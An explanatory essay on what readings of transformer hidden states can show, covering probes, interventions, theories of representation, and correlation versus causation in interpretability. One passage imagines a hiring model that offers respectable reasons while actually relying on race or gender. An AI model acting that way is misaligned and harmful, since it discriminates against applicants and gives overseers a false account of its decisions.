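# Reading the meaning of hidden states in transformers: what correlation with outputs can and cannot show

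## Hidden states, and four claims one can make about them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other large language model. It takes in text and predicts what comes next. In between, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which many papers call activations. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what such networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs, and much of the work consists of reading hidden states. Researchers train small classifiers on them, translate them into words from the network's vocabulary, split them into simpler parts, or have a second language model describe them in English. Any of these methods can return a result like "this state is about basketball", which is harder to interpret than it looks.

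People want to read a network's internal states because its outputs give only limited evidence of what it has learned. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. They add that a behavioural test can show that a network has a capability, but not that it lacks one.

### From text to prediction

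The network first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. As an example, we use the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and assume each word is one token. The network looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding, which in a large model is thousands of numbers long. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things to them.

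The first step is attention, the only one that moves information between positions in the text. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. At every position, a head computes three shorter vectors from the hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. At the position of "of", a head might put most of its weight on "Jordan", so that the sum draws mainly on the value computed there. The second step is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a plain neural network that works on one position at a time.

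Both steps add their result to the vector that is already there. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, who leave out a rescaling step for simplicity:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the state between that layer's attention and its MLP. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that the state after any layer is the original embedding plus all the attention and MLP outputs added so far. This running sum is the residual stream. From here on, "hidden state" means the value of the residual stream at one token position after one layer.

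After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state at the last position by the unembedding, a fixed matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. For the Jordan prompt, "basketball" should score high and "teapot" low. To produce a longer text, the system picks a likely token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

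Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, stress that the prediction depends only on the final state at the last position, so any information relevant to the prediction has to reach that state. They also note that information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. The state at "Jordan" is therefore the same whether the text continues with "plays the sport of" or "played for the city of".

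The individual numbers in a hidden state are usually hard to interpret because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore tend to look for directions, which are vectors in the same space as the hidden states. Projecting a state onto a direction gives a single number. For example, that number would ideally be higher when the text is about basketball than when it is not.

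### What the state at "Jordan" may hold

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains the Jordan prompt in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of outside reviews that Anthropic invited for one of its papers. In his account, the network first adds together two facts at the position of "Jordan": the current token is "Jordan" and the previous one is "Michael". The MLPs, which Nanda likens to a database, use this sum as a key to look up what the network has stored about the man, including "basketball" and "Chicago", and write it into the residual stream. Later parts of the network retrieve the relevant item, and the model outputs "basketball".

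The lookup happens oddly early. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the word right after "Jordan", and nothing at that position indicates that the sentence will go on to mention a sport. So the model has to look up many facts about Jordan at once, and the state ends up with a lot of information that this sentence never uses.

Nanda expects a stable direction for "basketball" because a shared format is efficient when many parts of the network could produce the concept, many could read it, and other basketball players need much the same treatment. He allows that a network could be organised differently, and that a concept written by only one circuit and read by only one other may not use the shared direction. He also argues more generally that there must be something to find in the hidden states. The natural way to compute (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass goes through 7, which appears in neither the question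 nor the answer. Since the residual stream is the bottleneck between layers, it should contain the 7.

This is a sketch, if one that rests on a fair amount of earlier work on how transformers recall facts. Suppose it is right, and suppose a researcher reads the state at "Jordan" and finds both "basketball" and "Chicago". There are at least four things the researcher might go on to claim about the first of them, and each takes more evidence than the one before:

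1. The sport is decodable from the state. Some reader can predict it.
2. The network uses it. Change the sport in the state, hold the rest fixed, and the output changes.
3. The state represents the sport, in the sense that it stands for the sport and could get it wrong.
4. The reading explains the output. The network produced "basketball" because of the thing that the reading names.

### Decodable, and used

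We can define decodability exactly as the mutual information between the sport Z and the hidden state h, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h). Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the sport before seeing the state, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. If a list contains equal numbers of athletes from four sports, H(Z) is 2 bits. States that determine the sport carry all 2 bits, and states that only separate two of the sports from the other two carry 1 bit.

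Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that a single hidden state has no mutual information with anything. A message carries information only relative to a way of decoding it, and the decoding has to be worked out from a whole set of states. "The state at 'Jordan' contains basketball" is therefore shorthand for a claim about how states vary across many athletes.

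The usual decoder is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from hidden states. Harding explains, following earlier work, that a probe's average error can never fall below H(Z | h), so a good probe guarantees a certain amount of mutual information. A bad probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because a better probe might find it. The first claim is false only if no decoder of any kind could beat guessing on athletes outside its training data, which is hard to establish. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, gives the customary description of a classifier that performs well: "we say that the model has learned information relevant for the property". The word "learned" already suggests a stronger claim. "Chicago" also passes this test, although it doesn't contribute to the answer.

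If the network uses the sport to complete the prompt, erasing the sport from the hidden state at "Jordan" should lower the probability of "basketball" at the end of the prompt, while erasing the city, "Chicago", should leave that probability unchanged. If erasing the sport makes no difference, that is evidence against the second claim, although the network could still be using information about the sport from a part of the state that the erasure missed.

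Harding attaches two conditions to such a test. First, the output has to get worse in an expected way. In an anonymous referee's example, a network completing "the man with the children" puts 99% on "is" and 1% on "are", and a researcher removes what looks like the information about singular and plural. If the split moves to 50–50, the network was using that information. If it moves to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the researcher has damaged something other than the information about singular and plural. Second, the intervention has to leave everything else in the state alone. This is difficult because the same vector encodes both "basketball" and "Chicago", and an edit meant for one can easily disturb the other. Harding proposes checking that probes for the other properties return nearly the same predictions after the edit as before.

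Whether the network uses a piece of information also depends on the prompt. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan played for the city of", the network uses "Chicago" instead. So "the network does not use Chicago" may be true for one prompt and false for another.

### What representation adds

In machine learning, any hidden state counts as a "representation". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that on this usage the representational theory of mind becomes a theory that some states are causally relevant to the processing, which he calls "utterly vacuous". Harding wants to use the word in the sense that cognitive scientists need for explanations, where it supports statements like "had the system not represented this property, it would have failed at the task". Harding proposes that a pattern of hidden states represents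 a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and a state could in principle misrepresent the property.

Information and use repeat the first two claims. The possibility of error is new, and it separates a representation from a mere sign, such as smoke, which carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that the philosopher Fred Dretske takes carrying information to be factive, meaning that a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. If representing meant only carrying information, a network could not represent anything falsely, so we could not explain its errors as false representations, which is a common way to explain them.

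In Harding's toy case, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone proposes that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we edit the hidden state so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, keep the other properties as they were, and run the rest of the network. If BERT now classifies the sentence as grammatical, the proposal passes the test. The same test can be applied to facts about athletes. Suppose the network answers "tennis" for an obscure basketball player, and we push the state at the player's name towards "basketball". If the answer becomes correct, the state encoded the wrong sport. Otherwise, the error lay elsewhere, perhaps in the retrieval.

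Yetman accepts most of this but rejects the error condition. On this view, a state represents a feature if four conditions hold together: the state carries information about the feature; the system can exploit that information; doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature; and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The last condition excludes information that plays no part in the behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets, but also about which ink the printer had in stock. A driver who navigates by the map does nothing related to ink, so the map does not represent ink. The "Chicago" in the Jordan state seems a bit like the ink if one considers only the sport question, but not once one considers the city question. This fits another of Yetman's disagreements with Harding, whose criteria tie representation to a particular task.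 For Yetman, a map should help explain every trip through the city, not just the one from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

Yetman argues against the error condition that whether a representation is correct does not by itself explain success or failure. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while a map that is right only about the highways works well for someone who keeps to them. This is a good objection to defining representation through success and failure, but a weaker one to using the correction test as evidence. If correcting the supposed content of a state also corrects the answer, in the way one would expect from that content, the result is hard to explain unless the label was roughly right.

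Herrmann and Levinstein require even more, because they are interested in a particular kind of representation, belief. They look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output, and propose four standards for it.

- Accuracy: the tag should mostly be right on questions where the network ought to know better than to get them wrong, such as well-settled facts.
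- Coherence: it should respect logic and survive rephrasing. If "Paris is in France" scores as true, "Paris is not in France" should score as false.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding should work for cities, numbers and everything else.
- Use: the network should rely on the tag in producing its output. Push "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the advice for a rainy day should get worse.

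Herrmann and Levinstein require more than accuracy because a probe can be accurate on one dataset without tracking truth in general. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes for truth that scored well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even though they had let the probes train on other negated sentences. The probes had found something that correlated with truth on the first dataset but not on the second. A probe could also track whether a statement is both true and easy to verify online, which would be nearly impossible to distinguish from truth on any usable set of test sentences. Marks and Tegmark also found some evidence against uniformity, in cases where the direction for truth differed between affirmative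 and negated statements about cities.

Herrmann and Levinstein regard Harding's error condition as redundant for their purpose, since anything that labels sentences as true or false can label one wrongly. Their standards can be met to different degrees. They acknowledge that uniformity is a pragmatic standard, which requires a representation to be useful to the people measuring it, and that what counts as uniform will change as the tools improve. This is reasonable for building instruments, but it makes whether a network has beliefs depend partly on how good the available decoders are. Someone who takes belief to be a fact about the network alone will find that hard to accept.

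The argument for demanding this much of representational claims is that people make them anyway, and rely on them to predict what a network will do in untested situations. Yetman contrasts representation with a look-up table, which stores inputs with their outputs and cannot produce an output for an input it has not stored. Patel and Pavlick tested something close to this contrast with colours. They gave a language model sixty examples pairing colour codes with names, then asked for names in a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's top three 34% of the time, against 13% when the pairs were random. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that every pair was wrong but the distances and directions between colours stayed the same, and the model got 36%. A grasp of that structure would have helped with the rotated colours in a way that memorised pairs would not.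 Yetman thinks such generalisation tests make the look-up table implausible in these cases, but do not conclusively prove representation.

Nanda describes factual recall as a database lookup, and which side of that contrast the Jordan example falls on depends on what the table contains. A list that paired "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" could be used to answer only one question. An entry that makes "basketball" and "Chicago" available to many later computations does much of what Yetman wants from a representation.

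The main objection is that no experiment can fully carry out Harding's tests, which, taken literally, cover every plausible way the rest of the network might decode a property and every other property that the edit must leave alone. Harding offers the criteria as an ideal for experiments to approximate. Two properties may also be so entangled in the training text that there is no fact about which of them a state represents. Many researchers settle for less. Barez and colleagues require only that a structure in the hidden states predict a concept and causally affect the behaviour that goes with it, which combines the first two claims. The first claim might be enough for someone who just wants an alarm, as long as the correlation continues to hold. Harding also leaves open the possibility that networks have no internal representations of linguistic properties, in which case every claim of the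 third kind would be false, however useful the readings were.

### Explaining the output

The fourth claim can fail even when the other three hold. Suppose that erasing the sport from the state at "Jordan" lowers the probability of "basketball" from 90% to 80%. The network uses the state, but most of that probability comes from somewhere else, maybe from a general tendency to finish "plays the sport of" with a popular sport. One could test this by replacing the name with an invented one. If "basketball" is still the most probable answer, the sport encoded in the state at "Jordan" is a poor explanation of the original answer.

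The state at "Jordan" is the same in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Michael Jordan played for the city of", because later words cannot affect earlier states. So further work on that state cannot explain why the network outputs "basketball" in one case and "Chicago" in the other. The difference arises at later positions, where attention retrieves one item and not the other, so an explanation has to include that retrieval. Barez and colleagues list this kind of incompleteness first among the limitations of mechanistic analysis. Researchers find one causal pathway and confirm that it matters, but cannot tell whether it is enough or only one of several.

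It matters more when the output is a decision about a person. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a language model that interviews job applicants and gives respectable reasons for its recommendations while relying on race or gender. A reading of its hidden states could mislead in the same way. "Relevant experience" may well be decodable from the states, and even have some effect, without determining who got the job.

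### Every weight known, no concepts supplied

Similar questions arise in neuroscience, where researchers have long decoded what people see or intend from brain scans and argued over what the decoding proves. In some respects, transformers are much easier to study. Researchers have what Herrmann and Levinstein call perfect low-level access, so they can inspect every weight and the hidden state at every layer. Unlike neuroscientists studying a person, they can also change a single component of a single state, see how the output changes, and then start again from exactly the same condition, because the network keeps no memory of the previous run.

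In other respects, a language model's beliefs are harder to study than a person's. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets or paying them for accurate forecasts. A language model cannot collect the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it. It also shares no evolutionary or cultural history with its interpreters, so they lack much of the common ground they rely on to understand each other. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model for these reasons.

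Harding observes that we can give a complete low-level description of the function an artificial network computes, but learn very little from it about how the network handles higher-level properties. The equations above describe every step from "Michael" to "basketball", but none of them contains a variable for sports. If one stage of the network were a probe that read off the sport and passed it on, a researcher could read that stage's output. But the later layers work on the whole vector and draw on many properties at once. The researcher therefore has to supply the concept "basketball", choose a decoder for it, and hope that the decoder resembles whatever the later layers do.

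The researcher's list of concepts may not be the right one. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts, and they deliberately don't require that humans have a word for it. Part of the hidden state at "Jordan" may represent such a concept, such as a grouping of athletes that consistently helps predict text but matches no category in English. A researcher who tests only for sports and cities would detect the part of this concept that overlaps with basketball and mislabel it as basketball.

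## When a correlation with the output reveals an effect on it

A researcher who runs a network on many prompts can record its hidden states and outputs and easily compute correlations between them. For example, some number in the state may tend to be high whenever the network answers "basketball". Sometimes such a number helps produce the answer, but a number can also correlate strongly with the output and have no effect on it. It is also possible for a number to affect the output without correlating with it. Both cases occur in examples small enough to work out by hand.

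### Two numbers and an output

In a simple example, a hidden state contains only two numbers, a and b. An athlete's name determines both: a tracks how strongly the name suggests basketball, and b how strongly it suggests Chicago. Both have mean zero and variance one. The researcher's list of athletes happens to include many basketball players from Chicago, so a and b have a correlation of 0.8. The output y is the score for "basketball", which the network copies from a, so y = a.

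Then b also has a correlation of 0.8 with the output y, because y equals a. Yet b has no effect on y, since changing b while holding a fixed leaves y unchanged. The correlation comes from the choice of athletes. With the same weights, it would be zero on a list where sport and city vary independently.

Regression on both numbers gets this right. It looks for the weights w_a and w_b that bring w_a·a + w_b·b as close as possible to y, measured by the average squared error. The solution is

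(w_a, w_b) = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where h = (a, b), Cov(y, h) holds the covariance of the output with each number, and Cov(h) is the covariance matrix of the state. Here Cov(y, h) is (1, 0.8), and Cov(h) has ones on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. So w_a = (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 1 and w_b = (0.8 − 0.8 × 1) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0, which are the true weights. Roughly speaking, the weight on b measures whether b still helps to predict the output among athletes with the same a, and it doesn't.

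This only works if the researcher has measured a. A regression on b alone gives b a weight of 0.8 and accounts for 64% of the variance in the output. The researcher could not detect the mistake from the data. If all the variables are Gaussian, a network that actually computed 0.8 times b, plus an unrelated contribution from elsewhere, could produce exactly the same table of b and y.

It also fails if a and b are identical in the data, say because every basketball player on the list is from Chicago and nobody else is. Then the weights (1, 0) fit perfectly, but so does any other pair that sums to 1, such as (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) or (3, −2). Software will still return one of these pairs, often the one with the smallest sum of squares, but the data give no reason to prefer it. A near-perfect correlation between a and b is almost as bad, because in practice the output also varies for reasons that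 neither number captures. The sampling variance of the weights then grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between a and b. That factor is about 2.8 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 50 at 0.99. More prompts of the same kind help only slowly, and not at all when a and b are identical. The researcher needs prompts in which sport and city are less closely correlated, or has to change one of the numbers directly.

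### An effect with no correlation

Let a and b be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the output be their product, y = ab. In a film review, for example, a could be +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", b could be −1 if the sentence contains "not" and +1 otherwise, and y could be the verdict. "Good" and "not bad" then both give y = +1.

The verdict is positive for half of the reviews with a = +1 and half of those with a = −1, so a has no correlation with y. By symmetry, neither does b. Linear regression on both gives the weights (0, 0). Even the mutual information between a and y is zero. Yet a and b together determine y, and flipping either number always flips the output.

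People who infer causes from data usually assume that such cases don't occur. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out which causal conclusions brain recordings can support. One of their rules is that a feature of brain activity is not a cause of a person's response if the two are statistically independent. The rule depends on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only where the causal structure makes them so. The product violates this assumption, because the independence comes from "not" appearing in exactly half the reviews. If "not" appeared in 40% of them, a would have a correlation of 0.2 with the verdict. Exact cancellation may therefore be rare, but a nearly cancelled effect is easy to mistake for noise in a modest sample.

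Measuring effects instead of correlations does not avoid this problem if the effects are averaged with their signs. The derivative of y with respect to a is b, which is +1 in half the reviews and −1 in the other half, so its average is also zero. A researcher who flips a in every review and averages the changes in the output gets zero again, even though every flip changed the output. Taking absolute values or squares before averaging prevents this cancellation.

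Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, study this kind of cancellation because the Jacobian lens, a method for reading hidden states as words, relies on an average of derivatives. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every number in the output with respect to every number in the state. They consider a small push to the state in some direction and express the strength of the averaged response as a product of three factors:

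- the average size of the response;
- lag coherence, which is how far the responses at different later tokens point the same way;
- context coherence, which is how far the responses in different contexts point the same way.

In the review example, the size is 1 and the context coherence is 0, so the product is 0. Their own example of low context coherence is adding "today is opposite day" to a prompt.

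Ostrow and colleagues also tested this on small transformers that had to predict sequences generated by three hidden two-valued variables. A key visible one token earlier determined whether a token showed a variable's true value or its opposite. For an ideal predictor, a variable's context coherence should equal the average value of its key, which is 1 if the token always shows the true value and 0 if it shows the opposite half the time. In the trained transformers, the variables' context coherence followed the predicted order, but it was well above zero for the variable with the perfectly balanced key. So cancellation may be less complete in a trained network than the arithmetic predicts. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards information that works the same way in every context, though they studied only toy models.

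### The text as a common cause

Sport and city were correlated in the first example because the same names determined both. A common cause like this is usual in a transformer. Weichwald and colleagues start from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two variables are statistically dependent, either one causes the other or a third thing causes both. The output of a run cannot affect the states that came before it. So if a state correlates with the output, either it affects the output or something else affects both, and the input text could always be that common cause. For example, "Michael Jordan" puts "Chicago" into the state and also leads to the answer "basketball" through a separate path.

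Weichwald and colleagues call a brain feature that correlates with a response "only potentially a cause". They are more confident in inferring that a stimulus caused a brain feature, because an experimenter can assign stimuli at random. Likewise, if a researcher randomly swaps "Jordan" for another name in the text and the hidden state changes accordingly, the name caused the change. This shows that the text affects the hidden state, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the state affects the output.

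Regression does not help if it omits the common cause. In an example adapted from Weichwald and colleagues, the researcher records two numbers, p and q, while the output y equals a third number, u, that nobody recorded. The numbers q and u are independent, and p = q + u, so y = p − q. Regressing y on p and q returns the weights (1, −1) and predicts y perfectly, although changing p or q would not affect y.

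A regression can also miss a real cause. If q affects the output only by affecting p, then q is a cause of the output, but its weight is zero once p is in the regression. A researcher who predicts the output from layers 5 and 10 together might conclude that layer 5 doesn't matter, even though everything in layer 10 was computed from earlier layers, including layer 5.

Neuroscientists cannot record everything in a brain, so they can rarely rule out a hidden common cause. With transformers it is possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a network together with a distribution of inputs as a causal model whose graph is simply the network's computation graph. In that graph, each layer computes its states from the states of the layer before, and nothing else carries the text forward. The text can affect the output only by way of the states at layer ℓ, taken across all positions.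 If H_ℓ stands for all of these states together and x for the text, then

P(y | H_ℓ, x) = P(y | H_ℓ)

and one says that H_ℓ screens off the text from the output. Once we know all the states at that layer, the text is of no further use in predicting what the network will do.

The prompt's effect on the output does not all pass through the state at a single position. For example, the state at "Jordan" does not reveal whether "sport" or "city" comes later in the prompt. Those words affect the output through the states at their own positions.

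The last position is harder to interpret, because attention has already gathered information from the whole prompt there. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different texts lead to different states at the last token, even after training. If this also holds at some intermediate layer, the exact state at the last position would determine the text. It would therefore predict the output as well as the network allows, and statistically screen off the text. But later layers still attend to the other positions, so changing the state at "Jordan" while holding the last position's state at this layer fixed can still change the answer. Screening off supports causal claims only if it holds when we set the states by hand. Otherwise we have the same problem as with identical a and b: if one state determines all the others, the data contain no cases where they vary separately.

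Including every position in a regression removes the hidden common causes, but it also means estimating many more weights. For a prompt of 20 tokens in a network with 4,096 numbers per state, there are 81,920 weights for each output. With fewer prompts than weights, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data. Even with enough prompts, linear regression would miss products like the one in the film reviews.

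### When the average derivative equals the regression slope

There is one well-known case in which passive observation gives an average effect exactly. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use it to explain what the Jacobian lens measures. Let the state h follow a Gaussian distribution, and let f be a smooth function from the state to the output that does not grow too fast. A theorem that goes back to the statistician Charles Stein then gives

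E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The left side is the average Jacobian, the average change in the output per small intervention on each number in the state. The right side is the matrix of regression weights, which we can compute from a table of states and outputs without intervening.

The proof uses integration by parts to rewrite the average derivative as −E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ], where s(h) is the gradient of the log probability density. For a Gaussian with mean μ, this gradient is −Cov(h)⁻¹(h − μ), which is linear in h, and substituting it gives the formula. For any other distribution, the gradient isn't linear, and the two sides of the formula can differ.

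If f(h) = h³ and h is a single Gaussian number with mean zero and variance one, the average derivative is 3E[h²] = 3, and the regression slope is E[h⁴] = 3. If h instead has a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, the average derivative is still 3, because it depends only on the variance. The slope rises to 6, because the Laplace distribution has heavier tails and the fourth power of h gives extreme values much more influence.

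Yan and colleagues give an exact expression for this gap. With r(h) for the difference between the true gradient s(h) and the one a Gaussian would have,

Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹ − E[J_f(h)] = E[(f(h) − E f(h)) r(h)ᵀ]

In the Laplace example this equals 3, as expected. The gap is at most √(E‖f(h) − E f(h)‖²) × √(E‖r(h)‖²), so it is small if the states are close enough to Gaussian, given how much the output varies.

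Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states in transformers are known to be far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues include a term for this, so the two groups disagree about how large that term is. In the open model Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the error from non-Gaussian states is largest in early layers and shrinks towards the output.

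Curvature causes a separate error, because no linear map can reproduce a curved function. Yan and colleagues measure it by the average squared error that remains after the best linear fit:

ε² = E‖f(h) − E f(h) − W(h − μ)‖²

where W is the matrix of regression weights. For the cube of a Gaussian number the output has a variance of 15, and the best line leaves 6 of it unexplained, even though the average derivative and the slope agree exactly. For y = ab with independent Gaussian a and b, both sides of the theorem are zero and the unexplained part is the entire variance of the output. So the theorem can hold perfectly while both of its sides miss the effect.

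To get a total error, Yan and colleagues add the squared curvature error to the squared gap between the slopes. But the curvature error is in units of output, while the gap is in units of output per unit of state. If ε is the curvature error, Δ is the gap and h is the state, then a prediction that uses the average Jacobian as its slope has an average squared error of ε² + tr(Δ Cov(h) Δᵀ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This equals their sum if the entries of h are uncorrelated and have variance one, but not in general. They report that the measured errors in Qwen3-8B agree with their theory, but this is hard to take as strong confirmation of the formula. They describe the work as in progress.

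Their account has a bigger problem, which would remain even if all hidden states were Gaussian. They treat the average of the present and future final states as a function of the state at a single position, although it depends on the states at every position. *Derivative-Free Estimation of the Score Vector and Observed Information Matrix* (2013), a statistics paper with no connection to language models, writes Stein's identity out for each coordinate separately, which makes it easy to see what is missing. If the states at all positions are jointly Gaussian, the regression weights for position t alone are

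Cov(y, h_t) Cov(h_t)⁻¹ = E[∂y/∂h_t] + Σ_{s≠t} E[∂y/∂h_s] Cov(h_s, h_t) Cov(h_t)⁻¹

The first term on the right is the average Jacobian at position t. The sum adds the effects of all other positions, each weighted by how strongly its state correlates with the state at t.

The first example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a and b are at different positions, both are Gaussian, and y = a as before. Because y is linear and the variables are Gaussian, both errors that Yan and colleagues consider are zero. But the average derivative with respect to b is 0, while the regression slope on b alone is 0.8. The whole difference comes from the sum, which is 1 × 0.8.

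The theorem does hold if f is defined as the expected output given the state at that one position. In the example, f(b) is then 0.8b, and its derivative is 0.8. But the Jacobian lens averages derivatives of the network itself, which differ from this one because they hold the other positions fixed. Positions in the same text share a topic and a language, among other things, so there is little reason to expect the correlations between their states to be negligible.

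### The weights that decode a signal and the pattern it leaves

Researchers often predict a property of the input instead of the output, such as which sport an athlete plays, and then use the decoder's weights to locate that property in the state. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that using the weights this way is a mistake. They had in mind a surgeon who needs to know which brain tissue supports some function and could cut the wrong tissue by relying on a decoder's weights.

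Their simplest example has two recording channels. The first contains the signal of interest plus a distractor, such as a heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. The second contains only the distractor, so x₂ = d. The best decoder computes x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal perfectly. Its weights, (1, −1), are equally large for both channels, although the second channel contains none of the signal. The decoder uses the second channel to subtract the distractor from the first.

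A classifier can even give an irrelevant channel more weight than a relevant one. In another of their examples, the average of the first channel is −1.5 in one experimental condition and 1.5 in the other, while the average of the second channel is the same in both. The noise in the two channels is correlated. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the second has a correlation of just 0.04. But the optimal linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition.

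Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, the weights w that extract a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. They prove that for every linear decoder there is exactly one matching pattern, provided that whatever the signal leaves unexplained in the data is uncorrelated with it. For a single decoded signal ŝ, the pattern is proportional to

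Cov(x) w = Cov(x, ŝ)

In the heartbeat example, if s and d are independent and have variance one, Cov(x) has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), so the signal appears only in the first channel. In the example with two conditions, the pattern is again proportional to (1, 0). In general, the filter and pattern are proportional only if the channels are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say is hardly ever true of real brain data. But if the decoder has extracted a mixture of the signal and something else, the pattern will describe that mixture rather than the signal alone.

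The direction that best decodes a property from a hidden state can therefore differ from the direction in which the property shifts the state. This difference matters to anyone who wants to change the property by adding a direction to the state.

Regression weights are sometimes more informative than patterns. In the sport and city example, the weights are (1, 0), and multiplying them by the covariance matrix gives the pattern (1, 0.8). The pattern shows that a copy of the signal is present in b, but only the weights show that b has no effect on the output. What a pattern shows depends on whether the target is a stimulus or a response, a distinction made by Weichwald and colleagues. If the target is a property of the text, which the researcher can vary at random, the pattern shows how the text affects the state. When the target is the output, the pattern consists of correlations, and all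 the earlier warnings about common causes apply.

### Why a layer cannot add information about the text

Because each layer computes its states only from those of the layer before, there is also a limit on what researchers can find by reading later layers. Let Z be any property of the text. The data-processing inequality states that

I(Z; H_{ℓ+1}) ≤ I(Z; H_ℓ)

so the states at the next layer, taken together, carry at most as much information about Z as the states at this one. The reason is simple. Anyone who has H_ℓ and the network's weights can run the next layer and obtain H_{ℓ+1}. If H_{ℓ+1} allowed a better guess about Z, they could make that same guess starting from H_ℓ.

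This is consistent with Nanda's account, where the MLPs look up Jordan's sport and write it into the residual stream. The weights are the same for every athlete and the name determines the sport, so the embeddings of the names carry all the information about the sport before the first layer. A decoder with its own table of athletes could read the sport from them.

Layers need not lose information either. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reconstructs the prompt from the final states of the small language model GPT-2 at all positions. Under conditions that GPT-2 meets, no two prompts produce the same set of final states, so only one reconstruction is correct, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. If the final states determine the prompt, so do the states at every earlier layer, and every layer carries the same information about every property of the prompt. With no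 restriction on the decoder, the sport is therefore as decodable from one layer as from any other.

Layers do change how easily the information can be extracted. In the film reviews, a state that contains a and b carries one full bit about the verdict, but a linear decoder does no better than guessing. If the next layer computes c = ab and adds it to the state, the linear decoder becomes perfect, while the mutual information stays at one bit. The later layer puts the verdict in a form that a linear decoder can use, though a researcher who saw only the decoder's scores might conclude that the verdict first appears there.

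The inequality applies to all positions together, but a single position can gain information when attention brings it in from other positions. The embedding of "Jordan" is the same whether the word before it is "Michael" or "River", but after one or more attention layers the state at "Jordan" can distinguish the two.

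## Classifiers trained on hidden states

To test with a probe whether an athlete's sport is decodable from a network's hidden states, a researcher would go through these steps:

1. Choose a property and its possible values, such as basketball, tennis, football and golf.
2. Collect text with known labels, for example a few thousand sentences that each name one athlete.
3. Run the network on every sentence and save the hidden state at one position after one layer, say at the last token of the name after layer 12.
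4. Set some of the athletes aside and fit the classifier to the states of the others.
5. Measure how often the classifier is right about the athletes it has not seen.

The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. The most common probe is linear and computes

p(y | h) = softmax(W h + b)

where W has one row for each sport. W h + b is therefore a list of four scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and b until the correct sports get high probabilities. With only two classes, this amounts to projecting the state onto one direction and checking which side of a threshold it falls on.

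The held-out athletes are essential because a linear probe on states of 4,096 numbers each can usually fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 examples. Many probing datasets are smaller than that. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found sizes from a few hundred examples to more than 100,000 in common collections. The researcher should also split the data by athlete, not by sentence. Otherwise the probe could memorise that Jordan goes with basketball and repeat this on the test sentences.

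High accuracy on new athletes is evidence that the sport can be decoded at that layer and position, for text like the test sentences. Whether an accuracy counts as high depends on what it is compared with. *Probing Classifiers* lists several comparisons researchers use, such as always guessing the most common label, probing plain word embeddings, or training a separate model for the task to get an upper bound. Low accuracy does not show that the information is absent, since it may be at another position or need a non-linear probe, or the probe may have been trained on too few examples.

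### Random labels and selectivity

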